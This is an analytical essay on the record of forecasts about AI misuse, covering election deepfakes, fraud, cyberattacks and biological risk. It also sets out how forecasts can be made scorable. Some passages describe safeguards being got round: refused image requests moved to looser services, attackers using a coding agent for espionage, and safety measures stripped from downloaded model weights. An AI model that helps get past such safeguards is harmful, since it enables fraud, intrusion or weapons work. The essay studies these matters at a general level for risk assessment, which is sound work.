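Some sceptics assumed that the pattern of one election year would last. *Why didn't AI 'happen' in 2024's elections?*, by the political advertising monitor Who Targets Me, argued that most campaigns wouldn't risk their reputations on tools they couldn't control, and that professionals don't fabricate material about opponents because doing so hurts the campaign. Two years later, professional campaigns aired fabricated material about opponents on television. Simon and Altay made a milder version of the same error when they wrote that the rarity of AI persuasion in 2024 "necessarily constrains its potential effects". That was true of 2024, but the constraint was much weaker by 2026.

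The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) avoided this error and described the tactics of 2024 as very likely "just the beginning". The sceptics can reply that their main claim was about whether AI would influence voters, not how often campaigns would use it, and nobody has shown that the 2026 advertisements changed an election result.

Another error was to attribute deepfakes' small impact to the poor quality of the tools at the time. Gizmodo's *Deepfakes Had Little Impact on 2024 Elections Because They Aren't Very Good* makes this argument in its title, and Vice's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* made it more crudely. Vice conceded that convincing deepfakes might cause trouble one day, which is the best defence of this position. But if poor quality had been the main obstacle, the much better video of 2026 should have clearly increased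 deception, and no such increase has appeared so far. Alexander avoided this error. He assumed that AI would probably learn to write as well as he does, but still doubted that its propaganda would work.

The remaining error is to treat unmeasured effects as absent. PetaPixel's title states that deepfakes had little effect, and the IET made a similar claim about European elections, although hardly anybody had measured the effects. Simon and Altay more carefully concluded that the evidence rules out large effects, which would have shown up in polls or turnout even with poor data, but not subtle ones.

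Their reasoning implies that finding no traces is strong evidence against a large effect but almost none against a small one, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a large effect had a 20 percent chance of occurring and would leave visible traces 80 percent of the time. If nobody finds traces, the chance that it occurred falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 5 percent. Now suppose a small effect had a 50 percent chance of occurring and would leave traces only 5 percent of the time. If nobody finds traces, the chance that it occurred falls only to about 49 percent.

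### Why the debate leaned towards alarm

Simon and Altay also try to explain why people who raised the alarm got so much attention. They start with technological determinism, the belief that technology is a main and unstoppable cause of social change. People who hold this belief tend to expect either wonders or disasters from a new invention. Simon and Altay see the fear about elections as part of a recurring cycle that includes earlier fears about radio and Photoshop.

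They add six more specific causes:

- Companies and experts gain from claims that the technology is powerful, even when the claim is that it is dangerous.
- Computer scientists dominate the debate, although they aren't necessarily experts on society.
- Bold claims get more attention than careful ones, and attention brings funding.
- Politicians want to be seen to act, and technology is an easier subject than inequality.
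- Many people believe that a technology is easiest to control early, so they hurry.
- Some people have seen digital tools used against democracy in their own countries and are sincerely worried.

Parts of this explanation fit the record well. Firms that sell deepfake detection published many of the most frightening growth rates, and others repeated Europol's cautious sentence as a firm prediction. Simon and Altay cite research that found media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch.

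Other parts fit less well. Kapoor and Narayanan are computer scientists and were among the leading sceptics, while Chesney and Citron are law professors. Self-interest can also lead people to understate harm, since Meta and OpenAI benefit when people believe their products did little harm. Deloitte, which sells advice on fraud, had a reason to exaggerate, yet total losses have stayed fairly close to its projections. The desire for attention can't easily explain why forecasters neglected sexual deepfakes, a subject newspapers would gladly have covered.

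Simon and Altay's evidence that the debate was skewed is also weak. They chart the share of news stories that contain the terms "AI", "elections" and "threat", but that would include stories arguing that AI is no threat to elections. A motive for exaggerating also doesn't make a forecast false. Their case that the fears were exaggerated has to rest on the evidence about persuasion and reach, which is much stronger.

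Some sceptics go further and argue that the alarm itself did harm. The abstract of *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2025) describes the panic as more of a problem for democracy than the AI images were. This claim needs evidence as much as the alarmed forecasts did, and American voters' confidence in how elections were run was much higher after 2024 than after 2020. In *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay (2025) warned that alarm can lead to bad laws and lower trust, but conceded that overreacting to AI may do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

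### Whether preparation prevented the harm

People who heed a warning may prevent the harm and make the warning look false. In *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, Frazier (2025) credits AI companies that tightened their rules and monitored their users. He also credits state attorneys general such as New Hampshire's, who traced the robocall imitating Biden, and New York's, who opened a hotline for voters. If preparation explains why AI did not upend the elections, these measures should have blocked the main ways to cause harm, and places without them should have seen more of it.

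The most public measure was an accord that 27 companies signed in Munich in February 2024. They made eight commitments, including to detect and label deceptive AI content about elections. The Brennan Center compared the companies' own reports with these commitments. It found that 85 percent had answered a US senator's questions, but fewer than half had sent a report for the accord's website or replied to the centre. On average, each set of answers covered about two-thirds of the commitments, and outsiders could verify very little. Just Security also criticised the lack of concrete benchmarks. The accord provides no way to tell how much useful work, if any, the companies did.

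*Elections dodge deepfake threat* (Axios, 2024) reports that Meta told journalists its "existing policies and processes proved sufficient". If that is true, it counts against the argument that warnings averted harm by prompting preparation, because the latest warnings can't have prompted policies that already existed.

Refusals by AI companies are easier to check. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned news headlines into 400 requests for images of American politicians. They sent these to three image generators every week from August to November 2024. OpenAI blocked only 17 percent of the requests, but it automatically rewrote the rest, and only 1 percent of the rewritten requests still named the politician. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the vote, then began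 blocking about 64 percent. StarryAI blocked nothing.

OpenAI's safeguards were quite effective for its own product, but people it refused could use another service. xAI's loosely restricted image generator left an even larger gap, because its users could post the images directly to a major social network. Many did, and there was still no sign of mass deception. This is probably the best evidence that refusals weren't the main reason none was seen.

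The timing of the measures also raises doubts about their effect. Frazier notes that Anthropic extended its election rules nearly halfway through the year, after several countries had voted, yet nothing suggests that those countries fared worse. The comparison is weak, because Anthropic's earlier rules already banned election misinformation and observers collected less evidence in some of the countries that voted early.

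The evidence that the ruling on AI voices in robocalls worked is stronger, because nobody repeated the New Hampshire call, as Tuquero notes. However, only one such call was known before the ruling, so there could easily have been no more even without it.

State laws on AI-made political advertisements did not stop them in 2026, even though more states had such laws than in 2024. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, partly blame the patchwork of state rules for the number of advertisements without a disclaimer. In the September count, these made up 78 percent of the spending. The laws may have discouraged some sponsors, but some of the best-known AI-made advertisements still appeared in Texas, which has had a law since 2019.

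South Korea went much further with a law, passed in December 2023, that bans deepfakes in election campaigns for 90 days before a vote. Violators face up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*. Yet *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) reports that the authorities detected 388 illegal items in the 2024 general election and 10,510 in the 2025 presidential election. By May 27, 2026, a week before local elections, they had requested the deletion of another 10,319 posts, according to Digital Today.

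This 27-fold rise suggests that the strict ban did not keep people from making deepfakes, though quick deletion may still have limited how many voters saw them. Part of the rise may also reflect harder searching by the authorities, who had a team of 440 people and new detection software in 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that supporters complained about losing posts they had made as fans, so many of the items probably weren't meant to deceive. Most people were also unlikely to be penalised. By May 20, 8,832 deletion requests had led to two criminal complaints, one request for an investigation and 32 warnings. Officials said they had trouble finding fakes in private group chats.

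An ordinary failure did visible damage in the June 3 local elections. Polling stations in southern Seoul ran short of ballot papers, hundreds of people protested, and claims of fraud followed (Park, 2026, *Ballot shortages damage public trust in June 3 local elections*).

A proper comparison would need a country with no safeguards, and there may not be one. Britain had no law specifically against election deepfakes in 2024, and researchers there confirmed only 16 viral cases, but its media and older election laws are safeguards too. In India, the AI artist Sahid SK told NPR that "everybody's afraid of legal notices" (Michigan Public, 2024). He meant defamation suits from angry candidates, which were a risk long before anyone warned about AI.

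Preparation therefore probably prevented some fakes, especially from people who could be identified and sued. It does not explain well why there was no large effect in 2024, because people still had plenty of ways to make and post fakes. The argument may be stronger for fraud, where British and Australian losses fell while American losses rose, although Britain and Australia were fighting fraud of every kind.

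### Ordinary errors and errors special to AI

Experts make many of these errors on other subjects. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. The experts did worse on average than simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. For fraud, continuing the earlier trend gave a 2025 estimate almost as close to the actual figure as Deloitte's base case.

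Tetlock also found that experts who appeared in the media more often tended to be less accurate, which supports Simon and Altay's point about attention. When the experts were wrong, they often said that the event had nearly happened, that only their timing was wrong, or that it had been better to err on the side of caution. People who warned about AI have used all of these defences. Each can be correct, as the timing defence was for the 2026 advertisements, but a forecaster who may use any of them can never be proved wrong. By contrast, every participant at the last meeting of one group of experts on AI and elections admitted having expected AI to play a bigger role in 2024, according to a report that Simon and Altay quote.

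People tend to overestimate how likely vivid scenarios are, whatever the subject. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. A detailed story about a fake released on the eve of an election may seem likely for the same reason, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

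Fewer errors seem specific to AI, and those come mainly from how quickly the tools change. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, skilled generalist forecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts about 9 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* praises two forecasters' predictions for 2025 as very accurate and notes that they mostly erred by underestimating AI companies' revenue. Their record is weak evidence about forecasters in general, since successful ones are easy to pick out afterwards.

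Forecasters in these cases underestimated how quickly AI would improve, while people alarmed about AI overestimated its effect on voters. Both errors are possible because AI can improve quickly without having much effect on voters. Someone who corrects for past alarm by assuming that AI will improve slowly would be adjusting the wrong forecast.

### Scorecard

The table compares the best-known alarming forecasts with events up to December 2026. The forecasts were most accurate about the direction of change, which is the easiest part to predict because people nearly always use a tool more as it becomes cheaper and better. They were much less reliable about who would use generative AI and how the harm would come about.

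| Domain | Direction | Timing | Size | Actor | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Right about growing use | About one US election cycle too early | Too high for 2024; small effects remain unmeasured | Mostly wrong for the US, where open domestic sponsors dominated | Partly right; some last-minute forgeries, but many more attack advertisements and caricatures |
| Covert campaigns | Right | Roughly right for adoption | Too high for the reach of mass-produced posts | Right | Right about lower costs; polished articles did better than sheer volume |
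| Fraud | Right | Roughly right | Total losses near the projections; AI's contribution unknown | Right | Right about cloned voices and tailored messages; little proof that poorer victims became targets |
| Public trust | Partly right; trust in news fell, but the decline began earlier | No sudden collapse by 2026 | Too high | Right that politicians would deny genuine evidence | Doubtful; denials worked better against text than against video |
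| Sexual images | Right where anyone forecast it | Late; the harm was common by 2019 | Too low, or not given | Right about women as victims; few foresaw classmates as offenders | Mostly missed, especially an image generator built into a social network |
| Wrong voting information from chatbots | Mostly missed | Not forecast | Not forecast | Missed; no malicious user is needed | Missed; voters ask the question themselves |

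## What the record implies for forecasts about more capable AI

The most prominent current forecasts about AI misuse concern cyberattacks and biological weapons. The record on elections, propaganda and fraud can't supply a probability for either, but it suggests looking closely at the steps between what a model can do and the harm. There is already a lot of evidence about those steps for cyberattacks, but very little for biological weapons. Nobody is known to have started an epidemic with AI's help, which is the outcome people fear most.

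### The main forecasts

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reviews the evidence on the most capable AI systems. According to the report, progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically by 2030. It concludes that AI already helps attackers break into computer systems and could lower the expertise needed to make biological or chemical weapons. But it doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe of either kind is, so most of its discussion of future harm is a warning. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which early rules may be ineffective and hard to undo, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

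AI companies set capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. Twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025. *AI and biological risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the two main thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic use for biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can substantially help novices, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons, and the higher one if it can substantially help experts develop new threats.

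In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards for its lower threshold, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5. Neither company had definitive evidence that its model could help a novice enough to meet the threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, both acted as a precaution. These decisions therefore shouldn't be treated as predictions that novices would succeed, or scored as failures if novices don't.

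The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) gives probabilities. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent when the experts assumed that AI would soon match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

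Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. As with the Mathematical Olympiad, forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

The two percentages also indicate how unlikely the experts thought it was that AI would soon pass the test. The overall figure of 0.3 percent averages the risk if AI soon passes and the risk if it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each. Someone who puts the first risk at 1.5 percent can give AI at most a 20 percent chance (0.3 ÷ 1.5) of soon passing. If the chance were higher, the overall risk would exceed 0.3 percent even if the second risk were zero. This limit doesn't apply exactly to the medians of a group, but the medians here fit the late dates the participants gave.

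Taken literally, the experts' forecast for 2028 is now 1.5 percent, because AI has passed the test on which that figure was conditional. But the experts may have raised their forecast for reasons beyond the test itself. An expert may have reasoned that if AI passed this early, many other abilities would arrive early too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later survey by the same institute, taken after o3 had passed the test. The median forecast of its 77 participants for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3 percent. The two groups were not the same, so this doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

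The experts in the first survey also thought that safeguards would help a lot. They estimated the risk at 1.25 percent a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers also had to keep the weights of the most capable models private and make their safeguards hard to bypass, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. In the experts' judgement, then, these measures would remove almost 90 percent of the increase in risk from AI. That figure depends heavily on the rule about weights, since users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

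### Cyberattack

The sceptics' argument about distribution offers little reassurance about network break-ins, because an intruder doesn't have to reach an audience. An intruder needs only one weak point and finds out almost immediately whether an attempt has worked, so an AI agent can try, fail and adjust many times a day.

In 2025, AI systems were still uneven at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bengio and colleagues describe a US government competition in which one system found 77 percent of the flaws organisers had planted in real software. Another system finished in the top 3 percent of a contest for high-school students but solved no problems in a professional one. They also warn that AI may do worse in real attacks than in tests, because attackers often can't see their target's code.

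In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed the first widely reported case of AI carrying out most of a large espionage campaign. The attackers, whom the company suspected of working for the Chinese state, had used its coding tool against around 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* reports that most of the attacks failed, but Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers breached a small number of organisations.

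Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Outside researchers doubted this, as headlines collected in the AI Incident Database show. The figure is hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as a unit of work. If an AI agent carries out 900 routine steps and a person makes 100 decisions, AI has done 90 percent of the 1,000 actions, but the operation may still have been impossible without the person.

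Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, criminals and lone individuals were using AI agents to run attacks. In most of the operations it describes, the agents directed or carried out the attack while people chose the targets. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

An earlier analysis by Anthropic is more useful for that purpose because it has a denominator, the 832 banned users it covers. Anthropic rated 33 percent of them as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 percent in the next six. Only 6.5 percent had used AI to move deeper into a network they had already entered, which is one of the harder parts of an attack. The rise in the share of riskier users could mean that attackers had become more dangerous or that the company had become better at catching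 the dangerous ones.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doesn't sell AI models, which makes its evidence more independent. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were running AI agents with software that security testers had developed, often using cheap open models. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the agency thought that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But an agent could find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

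Some of these attacks cost victims money. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, warned of attackers who abused companies' trusted procedures to trigger unauthorized payments.

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which someone used, or probably used, AI. It lists 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. In every case from 2024, AI only assisted a person. It carried out part or all of the attack in 13 cases from 2025 (16 percent) and 79 from 2026 (45 percent). The site's editors judge that AI ran 25 of the attacks on its own. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world, although they may have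 been using a stricter definition.

This collection, like the lists of political deepfakes, includes only published cases. It also includes deepfake scams such as the Arup video call, which many people would not call hacking. Only 57 of the 289 cases come from two or more independent publishers. The growing share of attacks that AI carried out is probably more informative than the growing total, but journalists and security companies find autonomous attacks more interesting to write about.

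None of this shows how much damage AI has added. Bengio and colleagues think AI very likely contributed to the recent rise in phishing and deepfake fraud, but played a limited and probably secondary part in the rise in data theft. The evidence supports a forecast that AI will make familiar attacks faster and more frequent, but there is much less evidence that it will lead to new kinds of attack.

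### Biological misuse

Making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill as well as information. An experiment can take days or weeks to fail, and a beginner may not be able to tell why.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people acquire this skill. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the procedures. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

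Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the other group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

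The models in the trial included o3, which had outperformed 94 percent of experts on a written test of troubleshooting virology procedures, and Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had introduced its stronger safeguards. A model can therefore outscore most virologists on a test without noticeably helping a novice finish the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models also often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks.

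The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. Combining the results for all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI slightly hindered participants, to 2.6 times.

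The result is also hard to extend to later models. Hong and colleagues say it may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, since models improve and people get better at using them. For example, four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have commented on it. The trial didn't include trained biologists, who can judge a model's advice and may gain more from it.

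Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be in reality. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. The trial's result is therefore not simply an underestimate or an overestimate of the risk.

There is some evidence that people try to misuse AI for biology. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press article published by the Florida radio station WDBO. But "could have led" covers a wide range of conduct, and a blocked attempt doesn't show what the person would have achieved otherwise.

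Before the trial's results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict them. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The generalist forecasters came closest, predicting 8 and 16 percent, and the virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent.

Forecasters expected AI to pass a virology test years later than it did, and to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. These forecasts came from two surveys with different participants, but forecasts about elections also underestimated what AI could do and overestimated its effects. Someone who learns only that forecasters underestimated AI would wrongly raise every estimate, from AI's capabilities to the harm it causes.

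### Whether mild harms are a guide to catastrophic ones

All these comparisons assume that past misuse of AI is a suitable reference class (a set of similar cases from which to estimate a probability) for future misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a broad class in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They argue that researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but useful products take longer, and people and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged whole buildings around the motors.

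If AI spreads this slowly, society has time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. A model that writes a polite email can't distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster, but an email filter or a bank may be able to. The fall in British payment fraud fits this view, and so does the National Cyber Security Centre's finding that good practice still stops nearly all AI-assisted attacks.

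Critics dispute that AI is spreading slowly. In a 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that people were already adopting AI very quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. Slow adoption by the average organisation may also give a few attackers who adopt AI early an advantage for several years, because a hospital or a power company has to make sure that a security tool is reliable before depending on it, while a criminal can use a tool that fails half the time.

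Critics also answer that nobody can judge rare, catastrophic harms from frequent, mild ones. Suppose a hazard kills 100 people a year in 999 years out of 1,000 and a million in the other. The average is about 1,100 deaths a year, but someone with ten years of records has a 99 percent chance of seeing only ordinary years and would then estimate the average at 100. Epidemics behave somewhat like this. In 2020 the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied epidemics from the past 2,500 years and found that a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths.

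However, this answer could protect any prediction of catastrophe from evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability of an unprecedented AI disaster, and that governments shouldn't base costly restrictions on such estimates. But the lack of a sound estimate doesn't mean that the risk is low, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about how large the risk is.

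Much of the disagreement is about how societies adapt. They mostly learn from failures they survive. Companies often suffer small cyberattacks, so they can find out which defences work before a bigger attack comes. With biological weapons, the first serious failure could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor's reference class therefore fits ordinary cybercrime fairly well and biological weapons much less well.

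Even cyberattacks can have extreme outcomes. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House put at $10 billion. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that risks differ in severity and in the strength of the evidence for them, and finds strong evidence for cyberattacks and fraud.

The record of milder harms can still inform forecasts of the early steps towards a severe harm. It suggests that criminals will adopt a useful tool within a year or two and that a model's good test score is weak evidence of what users will achieve with it. The record does not help estimate how many people the worst outcome would kill.

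### What quiet years can show

Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent. The chance of three years without such an epidemic is 0.997³, or 99.1 percent, if the first person is right, and 0.985³, or 95.6 percent, if the second is. Three years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for one estimate over the other.

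The table extends this to other periods, assuming the risk is the same every year. The last column is for an observer who initially considers the two estimates equally likely to be right.

| Quiet years in a row | Chance if the yearly risk is 0.3% | Chance if the yearly risk is 1.5% | Observer's belief in the 0.3% estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 95.6% | 50.9% |
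| 10 | 97.0% | 86.0% | 53.0% |
| 50 | 86.1% | 47.0% | 64.7% |

It would take about 190 quiet years for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by ten to one. AI and the defences against its misuse will change many times before then, so nobody will ever have 190 comparable years of data. The Brier score doesn't help either, because after one quiet year the lower estimate scores 0.000009 and the higher one 0.000225, and both are nearly perfect scores.

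Yet the choice between the estimates matters. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, they imply an average of 300 and 1,500 deaths a year respectively. The second figure would justify five times as much spending on prevention.

A single epidemic would be much stronger evidence than a quiet year. It is five times as likely in any year under the higher estimate, so the observer's belief in that estimate would rise from 50 to 83 percent. This assumes that investigators could agree on the cause. Years after Covid-19 appeared, experts still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory, and it would be even harder to establish that AI had made a difference.

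Fraud, by contrast, is so common that forecasts about it can be tested quickly. Two years of data were enough to make Deloitte's conservative scenario look too low. If complaints arrive independently, chance would typically change a yearly total of 22,364 AI-related complaints by about 150, or less than 1 percent. A real increase of 10 percent would therefore be obvious within a year, though its cause might not be.

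Cyberattacks belong in both groups. Yearly data can test a forecast that AI will increase the number of break-ins, but they can hardly test a forecast of one attack that shuts down a country's hospitals. Several years without such an attack are only weak evidence that the risk is low, even if ordinary break-ins are falling.

### How to write a forecast that can be scored

A forecast should define its event so precisely that two people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's two surveys show how easily definitions change. The first asked about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage and explicitly included accidents such as laboratory leaks. Both produced a median of 0.3 percent, but for differently defined events, and neither forecast was about AI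 alone.

Forecasters should also name who will decide whether the forecast came true. When a company judges whether its own model has crossed a threshold, the outcome depends partly on how cautious the company is. It is better to rely on an outside body or a published dataset.

A forecast's date is of little use unless the forecast also clearly defines the event. *AI and biological risk* gave late 2025 as its median forecast for when AI would be able to support novices in acquiring and deploying biological weapons. That date has passed, but people can still disagree about whether the forecast came true, because "support" could mean answering a few questions or making the difference between failure and success. Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't settle the question because it covered neither acquisition nor deployment.

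A forecast that AI-assisted attacks will double could come true simply because more victims notice that AI was used, so it is safer to forecast a share of a random sample. For example, 43 percent of businesses in the British government's 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey said they had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. A forecaster could give a probability that this share will exceed 50 percent in 2028. The survey doesn't show whether AI was responsible, so the forecaster would need a second measure, such as the share of investigated break-ins in which specialists found traces of an AI agent.

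For rare catastrophes, the most useful forecasts are about the earlier steps that could lead to them, because these steps produce evidence long before the final harm does. The table lists possible indicators for each step.

| Link | Cyberattack | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The tool can do it | Share of realistic test networks that an AI agent can break into | Success of novices and trained biologists in laboratory trials, with and without AI |
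| Someone uses it | Share of investigated break-ins with traces of an AI agent | Number of users banned for seeking such help, per million users |
| It reaches a target | Share of organisations in a random survey that suffered a break-in | Share of suspicious test orders that sellers of synthetic DNA fail to stop |
| It does harm | Yearly losses and days of lost service | Outbreaks that investigators trace to a deliberate or accidental release |

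Some forecasts of this kind already exist. After learning the result of Hong and colleagues' trial, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts have an event, a date and a denominator, but a trial of the same size may be too small to score them. In a group of 77 people, the difference between 7 and 11 percent is about three people, which could easily be luck. To tell the two rates apart reliably, each trial would need roughly 800 people with access to AI. A small trial would still show a much larger effect, such as 25 percent of the AI group succeeding and 5 percent of the other group, which would be about 19 people against 4.

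Finally, forecasters should write down in advance what would change their minds. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to do this. The median forecast risk of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent a year if a repeat of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely, and to 1.3 percent if half of all participants succeeded. The actual result was weaker than most forecasters had expected. After seeing it, 65 of them answered again: 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

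Writing these numbers down also exposes inconsistencies, because today's estimate should equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster now estimates 0.3 percent, sees a 10 percent chance that the next trial will find a fivefold effect, and would move to 0.7 percent if it did. Any other result should lower the estimate, on average, to about 0.26 percent. A forecaster who would stay at 0.3 percent after every other result should estimate 0.34 percent today.
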